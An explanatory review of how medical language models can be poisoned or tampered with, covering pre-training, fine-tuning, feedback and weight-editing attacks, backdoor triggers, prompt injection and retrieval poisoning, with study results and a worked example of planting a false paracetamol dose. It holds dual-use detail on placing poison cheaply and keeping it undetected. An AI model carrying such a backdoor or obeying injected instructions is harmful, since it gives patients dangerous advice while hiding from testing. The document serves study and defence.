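# Poisoned training data and altered weights in medical generative AI

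## What does it mean to poison or tamper with a medical AI model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Doctors and patients now use these models for medical work, and an attacker can make one give false medical information in two broad ways. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Weight editing means changing a finished model's weights directly to alter what it states as fact. After either attack, the model may answer nearly every other question as well as before, so a hospital could use it for a long time without noticing the change.

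### Where medicine uses generative AI

Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images or other content. The American Medical Association, a professional body of US doctors, asked physicians about AI of all kinds in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share of two years earlier. Another 30% use AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. AI scribes, software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, do some of this drafting. 19% use AI to reply to patients'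 messages and 17% to help with diagnosis. The doctors chose to take part and reported their own use, and the diagnosis figure may include image-reading software that generates nothing.

Patients' own use is harder to estimate because the AMA surveyed only their doctors. Of these doctors, 30% think most of their patients probably use AI, and 8% say most of their patients disclose it. The doctors were most comfortable with patients asking AI about medications and side effects, which 68% would sometimes or definitely want. Laboratories use AI too. *Generative AI in Medical Practice* (Chen and Esmaeilzadeh, 2024) describes systems that suggest research hypotheses and others that propose candidate drug molecules.

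### How developers make a model, and who could interfere

Suppose someone wants a medical model to output 8 grams as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for a healthy adult. The usual maximum is 4 grams, and an overdose damages the liver. This example can illustrate every stage.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses very large collections of general text. The developer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, according to an estimate cited by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), whose taxonomy of attacks on AI supplies many of the definitions used here. Developers get that much text by scraping it from the web. *Cybersecurity of Large Language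 Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that having medical experts screen it all would be impractical and far too expensive.

An attacker at this stage therefore needs only the ability to publish on sites that the scrapers collect from, not access to the model or the company that trains it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name online encyclopaedias, social media and news sites as places to plant text. NIST adds that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so a person who buys one of those domains can replace the content at its address. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

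In the paracetamol case, the attacker would publish pages that give the 8-gram limit but could not control whether the model learns it. The scraper may miss the pages, a filter may remove them, or the large amount of correct text about paracetamol may outweigh them. If the false limit does get through, it reaches every product later built on that model. Experiments have to determine how much false text this takes. Goh and colleagues cite one in which misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made the model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

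After pre-training, the model can continue any text, but it is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A developer might use questions paired with ideal answers or, for a documentation tool, notes from a hospital's electronic records. Tampering with these examples takes more access than publishing a web page. The attacker has to be someone who handles the examples, or get past someone who does, such as the compiler of a public dataset, a contractor who writes answers, or an employee with access to the files. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk framework with a worked example from health care, lists the conditions that make this attack possible: access to the training data or pipeline, a scheduled retraining, or missing data filters. Zhao and colleagues briefly describe a medical case in which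 an attacker inserts incorrect treatment guidelines into the fine-tuning set of a health care model. Our attacker would add some question-and-answer pairs with the 8-gram limit. Because the set is small, each false pair makes up a far larger share of it than a web page does of the pre-training text.

Hospitals can also train a model together through federated learning, in which they send model updates instead of patient data to a central server that merges the updates. An attacker who controls one participant's computers can submit an update that already carries the false dose, and the other hospitals never see the data behind it. NIST notes that researchers have designed most attacks on model updates for this setting.

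Training on human feedback usually follows. Reviewers compare answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. NIST observes that developers may recruit large numbers of reviewers. An attacker needs only a reviewer's account to begin. The paracetamol attacker would mark answers with 8 grams as better than answers with 4. But reviewers can only choose between the answers they are shown, so they cannot reward a false dose that the model never produces. This route therefore probably suits an attacker who wants to shift a general tendency, such as how readily the model recommends drugs, better than one who wants to plant a specific number. An attacker who can rewrite the stored comparisons is not limited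 to answers the model produces.

Finally, the developer releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change and publish again. These appeal to health systems because few can afford to train a model from scratch, and privacy rules often push them towards software that runs on their own machines, as Goh and colleagues explain. Many developers use Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the site's top four models have been downloaded over 250 million times.

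At this point the attacker can ignore training data. In the example, they would download a respected medical model, edit the weights so that it gives 8 grams as the limit for paracetamol, and publish the altered copy under a plausible name. They can test the result before anyone else sees it, which someone who plants a web page cannot do. However, they cannot control whether a hospital picks their copy. A supplier between the original developer and the hospital would have a better chance of getting an altered model used, as would an intruder who can replace the file on the hospital's own server.

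### One topic, everything, or only on a signal

An untargeted attack degrades the model as a whole. NIST classifies it as an "availability" attack because it makes a system unusable, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects the large drop in accuracy. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on only one topic. If a test of 1,000 medical questions contains one on the paracetamol limit, the tampered model's score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone to investigate. Attackers can also target a group of cases. For example, the false limit might apply only to questions about patients over 75, so a tester who asks about paracetamol for a younger adult would still get the right answer. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". That judgement rests mainly on work with classifiers, programs that sort inputs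 into categories, and most of the attacks behind it used images, so it applies to medical text by analogy.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or feature, called the trigger. A model with a paracetamol backdoor would give 4 grams to nearly everyone and 8 grams when the trigger is present.

Fendley and colleagues use the same notation to describe backdoors and other targeted attacks, which makes clear how they are related. A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer. The attacker applies a trigger function T to the question and a second function L to the answer, and the model trains on the pair (T(x), L(y)). If T inserts a signal, the model learns to give the false answer when that signal appears, and the result is a backdoor. T may also leave the question unchanged, so that T(x) = x, which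 the review calls an identity trigger. In that case, any user who asks the ordinary question can receive the false answer.

A backdoor is much harder to find by testing, because the testers don't know what to type, but the attacker's false dose stays hidden until the trigger appears in someone's question or notes. Without a trigger, the false dose can reach patients with no further action by the attacker, but anyone who checks the paracetamol limit will see the error. Fendley and colleagues describe triggers that consist of a concept or a type of sentence structure, as well as strange strings of characters. In medicine, a concept or sentence structure used as a trigger could occur in a genuine record with no attacker present.

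Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. If testers ask the model 50 questions about the paracetamol limit and 45 answers give 8 grams, the rate is 90%. The rate means little unless we also know how often an untouched model makes the same mistake and how well the attacked model performs on everything else, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance. Clean performance matters because an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice. Scoring also takes some judgement, because a language model answers in sentences rather than categories. Research groups might disagree on whether an answer that gives 4 grams as the limit but allows 8 "under supervision" counts as a success.

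Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest, and "model poisoning" varies the most. Goh and colleagues use it for direct manipulation of a model's weights, while Fendley and colleagues use it for any attack that alters the training procedure. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* applies it to malicious data fed into the training pipeline, which most others would call data poisoning. Two reported success rates for "model poisoning" may therefore come from attacks that require quite different access.

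### Errors, prompts and documents

A model can give the wrong paracetamol dose without being attacked, because language models make mistakes and absorb outdated or careless medical text from the web. NIST's taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks and excludes inaccuracy caused by flaws in design or implementation. The distinction makes no difference to a patient who reads "8 grams", but it matters to anyone investigating the error. A single wrong answer is not evidence of tampering, and a developer who treats planted text as an ordinary mistake may correct one answer and leave the source in the training data.

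Prompt injection is the attack most often confused with poisoning or tampering. The attacker hides instructions in the text the model receives when it is asked a question, and the weights don't change. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated patient conversations, half with injected instructions meant to elicit an unsafe recommendation, using three small commercial models. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected conversations and in 4 of the 108 controls. In a smaller test, injection led three flagship models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a simulated pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

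These results concern medical advice but are not evidence about poisoning. An attacker who injects prompts has to reach each conversation, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser, and a new conversation without the hidden text is unaffected. In the study, the bad advice often lasted within a conversation, with 75 of the 108 still showing it two turns later. By contrast, a false dose in a model's weights is present in every conversation with every user. The distinction is somewhat less clear for backdoors, since the trigger arrives in the input, as an injected instruction does. Goh and colleagues warn that staff can mistake a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system, and then look for an intruder when the fault is in the model they installed.

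Retrieval means looking up documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model as context. Many medical systems do this so that answers can draw on current guidelines or a hospital's own protocols. An attacker who gets a leaflet with the 8-gram limit into the document collection can make a model repeat that limit even if the model itself has not been tampered with. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) calls this "knowledge poisoning", which is easily confused with training data poisoning. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker needs control of the documents a model reads while in use or of the data it trained on. The hospital can keep the leaflet out of later answers by deleting it from the collection. Deleting it there does not remove any copy that a scraper has already added to a future model's training data.

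## How much false text must enter the pre-training data?

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

The 0.001% figure comes from a simulated attack on The Pile, a public dataset that developers often use for pre-training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the dataset with false medical articles written by an AI model, then trained language models on the result. The Pile also contains a great deal of biomedical research, so the models trained on sound medical text alongside the false articles.

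The team worked in three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery, TechSpot reports. At the higher doses, the models became far more likely to produce misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content than an unpoisoned model about medical concepts that the attack had not targeted, according to *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, an Ars Technica article that Kowatek's blog reposted. But the 60 topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each, so replacing even 0.5% of a topic's mentions means altering more than 1,000. The team therefore looked for the smallest dose that still had an effect.

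Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the result of an experiment in which researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with false text about vaccines. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. The false text consisted of 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5 to write. Across the whole project, the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

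The 4.8% is a rise over the untouched model. Tangermann doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many answers in a hundred were harmful. His headline calls the whole model "compromised", which is a much stronger claim than a rise of this size supports. The result also doesn't mean that the model reliably learned any particular false claim. In the paracetamol example, an effect like this would mean somewhat more bad advice about paracetamol, not an 8-gram limit in every answer.

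The $5 also covers only writing the false text. The researchers edited a dataset they already had, so they did not have to get anything past a scraper or a filter. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, writes that the researchers injected misinformation into models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but the paper's abstract describes an attack only on The Pile.

### A fixed number of documents

Later in 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the practice of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when a trigger appears. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens.

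The researchers pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in each setting and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

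To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

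Souly and colleagues checked this with another backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training with different proportions of poisoned text. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they were packed closely together. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the behaviour, which would make a few concentrated bursts less efficient. Poisoned text scattered across the web would mostly avoid this problem.

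Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and patients would not mistake the output for advice. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

### What the two readings imply for a larger corpus

The two results are close at the scales the researchers tested. Alber and colleagues used 1 million false tokens, and Souly and colleagues used 420,000. The results diverge when we extrapolate to the much larger datasets that developers now use.

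A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 150 times the size of the one in the vaccine test. If the attack's success depends on the share of false text, the attacker needs 0.001% of the corpus, or 150 million tokens. At 500 tokens per article, that is 300,000 articles, which cost $750 at the same price. If success depends on the number of false articles, 2,000 articles costing $5 are still enough. The vaccine test used only one corpus size, so it can't show which is right.

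How practical the attack is depends largely on which reading is correct, because getting 300,000 articles into a training set is much harder than getting 2,000 in. The difference in cost hardly matters, since almost anyone who wanted to do this could find $750. An attacker could also write 300,000 articles in two days at the team's rate.

### When false text has to compete with true text

A backdoor's success probably depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, because the trigger occurs nowhere in the clean text. No clean document trains the model to continue the trigger differently, and twenty times as much clean text changes this very little. Correct statements of the paracetamol limit, by contrast, appear all over the web, and a corpus 150 times larger probably contains about 150 times as many of them. The success of an attack may therefore depend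 on the false share of the statements about the same point, rather than of the whole corpus. This share is always 100% for an invented trigger, but for a well-documented dose it shrinks as the corpus grows unless the attacker keeps adding text.

Any answer is an inference, but several experiments bear on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to plant an opinion without any trigger. They pre-trained small models on text that favours one company over a rival. The three pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so we can work out how many of those tokens were poisoned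 and compare models with similar counts.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size (weights) | Share of training text | Shift towards the promoted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both comparisons, the share of false text differs by a factor of ten, but the shift is nearly the same. This supports the view that the number of false documents matters rather than their share, even for a belief with no trigger. But the models also differ in size, and larger models may learn more from each example. The web has no settled answer on whether Boeing is better than Airbus, so there was little text to contradict the false claims.

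The results are different for established facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 well-known items, varying the share of statements that were false. One question, for example, is what the inability to sleep is called, with insomnia as the true answer and narcolepsy as the false one. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and the rate passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which doesn't match these results.) The training text contained only statements about the chosen items, so the experiment measures the effect of the share of false statements on a topic but gives little evidence about dilution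 in a large corpus.

Other researchers have tried to implant specific false facts by training existing models on documents written for the purpose. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), this typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test of 40 false facts on a model with 8 billion weights. The rate of belief rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, and then only to 0.32 with 500. Neither experiment mixed its documents with billions of clean tokens, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to false facts in general.

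Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens has 200,000 correct statements of the 4-gram limit for paracetamol. An attacker who wants 10% of all statements about the limit to be false has to add about 22,000. If a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 150 times as many correct statements, the attacker has to add about 3.3 million. For a rare drug with 500 correct statements in the smaller corpus, the attacker would need 56 false ones there, or about 8,300 in the larger corpus. These numbers are hypothetical, but a new or rarely discussed treatment would probably be a much easier target than paracetamol.

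In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones when the share of false text was the same. So although an obscure fact may take fewer false documents to change, because there are fewer true ones to outnumber, it may not be easier to change at a given share.

If vaccines had about as many mentions in The Pile as an average topic in the study, 2,000 articles with one mention each would add up to only about 1% of the total. They still had an effect, probably in part because Alber and colleagues counted harmful content in the model's writing, which can increase without the model reversing its answer to any settled question. The web also already contains many false claims about vaccines, and some of that text may have strengthened the attack. A false claim that nobody else makes would not have this advantage.

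An attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall faces something closer to the share reading. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly follow

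Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. With C and a fixed, the same number of bad documents does less damage in a larger corpus, because ε is smaller. If a were 1, going from 100 billion to 15 trillion tokens would reduce the damage by a factor of 150. This formula describes general quality, though, not whether a model has learned one false dose.

### How false text reaches web-scale collections

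Some researchers doubt that attackers can get false text into the training data. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most experiments assume attackers have access to that data. Developers keep much of their data private and clean what they scrape. For the Llama models, for example, Meta filtered out unsafe and low-quality documents before training.

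In 2023, Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could gain access to training data by buying a domain on a dataset's list of web addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports their estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, for about $60. They also considered Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses and anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pre-training dataset.

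That last figure depends heavily on how much of a dataset is Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. If an attacker altered 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, about 0.004% of the dataset's documents would be false. This is still more than 0.001%, although that figure is a share of tokens rather than documents. Most pre-training text now comes from the wider web, so Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach it through comment sections, where people can add text to pages they do not own.

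They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set in stages:

- They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most large training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.
- When they put test comments into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text.
- After filters for format, language and quality, 5.5% of these remained.

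Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. Cleaning therefore removes most of the false text, as He and colleagues would expect, but not all of it. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages. Automated posting could manage that many.

The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the million tokens of the vaccine test would need about 20,000 surviving comments. By the same estimate, an attacker would have to try about 15 million pages to place that many, and more than 2 billion pages to place 150 million tokens. Comment sections are therefore a plausible route for a determined attacker if the count of false texts matters, but not if their share of the training data does. If share matters, the attacker would need sites that can hold long articles.

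Alber's team considered websites of this kind. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could place false articles in parts of a page that visitors don't see, and publish them when scrapers are due to visit. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising, another apparent route, doesn't work because the extracted page never includes the advertisements' text.

Cleaning also removes some kinds of poison better than others. Some developers have an AI model rewrite scraped text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed strings of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A false medical claim in ordinary prose looks like any other sentence, so it is more likely to survive cleaning than the documents that Souly and colleagues used.

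Graf and colleagues simulated these attacks and posted nothing on live sites, where defences against automated comments may stop many attempts. They also tested only one public set of filters, and companies' private filters may remove more text or less. The researchers warn that less widely used languages may be more exposed, because an attacker has less text to outweigh. This would matter for medical models that serve patients in those languages.

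### Whether later training removes the effect

A false claim in the pre-training data still has to survive the training that turns the model into an assistant. He and colleagues argue that this later training tends to dilute or overwrite poison. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a real assistant receives.

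In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish survived later training when only 0.001% of pre-training tokens were poisoned. A bias in favour of chosen products and factual claims, which needed no trigger, also survived. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues note that the larger ones trained on less text than is usual for their size.

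The most complete test so far concerns AI agents, which act on a computer as well as write text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them to be agents on entirely clean data. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor, so that a trigger would make the agent take a harmful action. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. With an artificial trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

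Those runs used about 100 million poisoned tokens, a hundred times as many as the vaccine test. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, with the artificial trigger. In a single run, the agent took the harmful action on 1.4% of prompts after all the later training. Those documents contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably, so either the more complex behaviour or the later training considerably raises the amount needed.

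The style of the poisoned text also mattered. Documents that stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while documents written as sample conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can easily replace a model's learned pattern of reply but doesn't change what it has absorbed as knowledge. False medical articles would also state their claims as fact in ordinary prose.

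Yet false beliefs without a trigger seem to fade more. At 0.001% poison, Graf and colleagues found a shift of 11.2 points towards the promoted company in their largest model (1.3 billion weights). After clean instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies, the shift was 2.3 points. With a hundred times as much poison, the shift after tuning was still only 2.6 points. Their larger models also kept a smaller proportion of the effect, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues were stronger in larger models.

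The trigger may explain the difference. Instruction tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which can change its answers to the questions the attacker targeted. The tuning data never include the trigger, so they don't train the model to stop responding to it as the attacker intended. This explanation is only plausible, because the two teams also used different later training and measured different things.

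Further training can also remove part of a false story and leave the rest. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of a finished model on Facebook posts that claimed Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The claim that there had been arson arrests then appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. With more training, the false number tended to disappear from the answers, but the story remained. A medical model might similarly stop giving the 8-gram figure but still suggest that the usual paracetamol limit is overcautious.

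In a separate experiment with false capital cities, Tian and Rizoiu found that training on the true facts restored the models' direct answers but not the decisions that depended on those facts. A developer who checks a correction by asking the model for a drug's maximum dose could therefore miss errors that remain in the treatment plans it drafts.

None of these tests of persistence used a false medical fact. The closest is the comparison of Pfizer with Moderna, which concerns a preference between companies. No one appears to have published a replication of the near-constant-number result on a model above 13 billion weights either. The pre-training experiments of 2026 used smaller models. Tian and Rizoiu included a model with 48 billion weights, but they started from a finished model, and it uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to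 be at least as vulnerable as theirs, since they saw no levelling off up to 4 billion weights. That is a reasonable worry for a false dose hidden behind a trigger, but the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that larger models would be less vulnerable to a false dose meant to be given to everyone.

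## What can poisoned fine-tuning data and feedback do?

An attacker who poisons web text has to get it past scrapers and filters, and the effect then has to survive fine-tuning. Poisoning the fine-tuning data avoids most of these obstacles. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as arguably the more accessible target, because changing the model's behaviour there takes much less data.

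### Why each example counts for more

Poisoning a given share of a fine-tuning set usually takes far fewer false examples than poisoning the same share of a pre-training corpus. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples, ten false ones make up 1% of the set. In a pre-training corpus of 100 billion tokens, 1% is a billion tokens, or about 2 million articles of 500 tokens each. Developers also usually train on a fine-tuning set several times. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 250 poisoned examples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern over three to five passes.

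Organisations typically collect fine-tuning examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and have trouble vetting them, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could also join a contractor's staff. Abtahi and colleagues list hospital staff who can add or change data as part of their jobs, without any access to the model's code: radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who maintain electronic records.

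Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a health care model, regardless of dataset size. But most of the experiments behind this range used general text and image benchmarks, and the claim mainly concerns backdoors. The most detailed test on medical text used no backdoor trigger and needed far more poisoned data.

### False answers about real patients

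In that test, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on false advice about real hospital patients. Their paper, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, uses 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from the critical care units of a Boston hospital. The researchers used GPT-4 to shorten the notes from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696, then used 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

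Each note came with three tasks:

- **Prevention:** say whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine. The false answers advised against it.
- **Treatment:** recommend drugs. The false answers added ibuprofen and warfarin, a blood thinner, which together can cause serious bleeding.
- **Diagnosis:** recommend tests. The false answers added unnecessary ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI scans.

For every note and task, the team generated an ordinary answer and a harmful one, then trained some copies of each model on the ordinary answers and others on the harmful ones. This comparison matters because the models' answers differed widely before fine-tuning. For example, the original Llama-2 with 70 billion weights recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients, and fine-tuning on the ordinary answers raised this to 87%.

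The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then after poisoned fine-tuning. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights, where known.

| Model | Covid-19 vaccine | Harmful drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 → 20.4 | 0.5 → 60.2 | 45.5 → 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 77.1 | 21.9 → 85.1 |
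| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 → 12.9 | 5.5 → 94.5 | 46.8 → 98.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 80.6 | 18.9 → 83.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5 → 2.0 | 0.5 → 80.1 | 17.9 → 80.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 91.0 | 23.9 → 90.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 85.1 | 16.4 → 81.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 74.1 | 28.4 → 87.1 |

(The journal prints PMC-Llama's last figure as 7.06%, apparently by mistake. The team's preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), gives 87.06%.)

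Recommendations for the other three scans also rose. The models gave reasons for their advice, which could make a harmful recommendation look considered. The researchers found cases where the models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The poisoned models behaved similarly when tested on 200 patient summaries from published case reports.

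These results appear to come from models trained only on harmful answers, the most extreme case. Yang and colleagues also mixed harmful and ordinary answers in different proportions. Attack success rose with the harmful share in every task. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at around 75%, while for vaccination and ultrasound it kept rising. Yang and colleagues conclude that these attacks need "substantial" amounts of poisoned data, more than attacks on simpler general tasks do.

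The lack of a trigger probably explains much of this. In a mixed set, ordinary answers to the same kind of question counteract the harmful ones, as true statements about paracetamol counteract false ones in pre-training. A technician who slips 20 false answers into a set of 1,000 would probably achieve much less than the table suggests. But someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it controls the whole set, and the researchers had this attacker in mind.

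Model size made little difference to safety. As the harmful share of the data increased, the Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion weights responded in much the same way, and after poisoning, all three Llama-2 models recommended the vaccine to no more than 2.5% of patients. Newer models were not reliably safer either. The researchers call Llama-3.3 more susceptible than Llama-2, which fits the drug results, but it still recommended the vaccine to more patients than Llama-2 did. They also suggest that GPT models resist poisoning better because of their broader knowledge. The table supports this only weakly, since GPT-4 recommended the harmful drug pair slightly more often than PMC-Llama. The team also fine-tuned the GPT models through a commercial service and the others with their own settings, so the results aren't quite comparable. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

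Standard medical exams would probably not have exposed the tampering. Yang and colleagues tested the GPT-4o versions on three sets of medical questions and describe the clean and poisoned versions as scoring at the same level. Most of the differences were small, but the model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on one set, against 67.7% for the clean version, and the model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 3.7 points below the clean version on another. Both gaps are larger than we would expect from chance, given the reported margins of error. A hospital, however, would have no clean version for comparison, and a score of 61% would not look suspicious on its own. A direct question about the Covid-19 vaccine would be far more revealing. The poisoned models' weights also tended to be larger, which might serve as a warning sign.

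### Feedback that favours one drug

Reviewers' comparisons of answers are another dataset that an attacker might reach. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and its training usually assumes that

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 88%. Comparisons that consistently favour one drug would raise the scores of answers that recommend it, and the main model would then learn to recommend that drug more often.

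Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured an effect of this kind on general models in *Best-of-Venom*. They added comparisons that favoured replies mentioning a chosen name in a positive or negative light. The six names included Pfizer, Coca-Cola and Shell. They added 2,000 comparisons to a dataset of 44,000, and 3,500 (1%) to another of 349,000.

The attack increased how often the reward model for the smaller dataset scored the planted reply above the one people had preferred, from 22% of cases to 88%. The model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so a routine check would not have detected the attack. The team then had the main model write 32 replies to each request, trained it on the highest-scoring one, and repeated the process. In most experiments, one round was enough to double the share of replies that mentioned the name with the intended sentiment.

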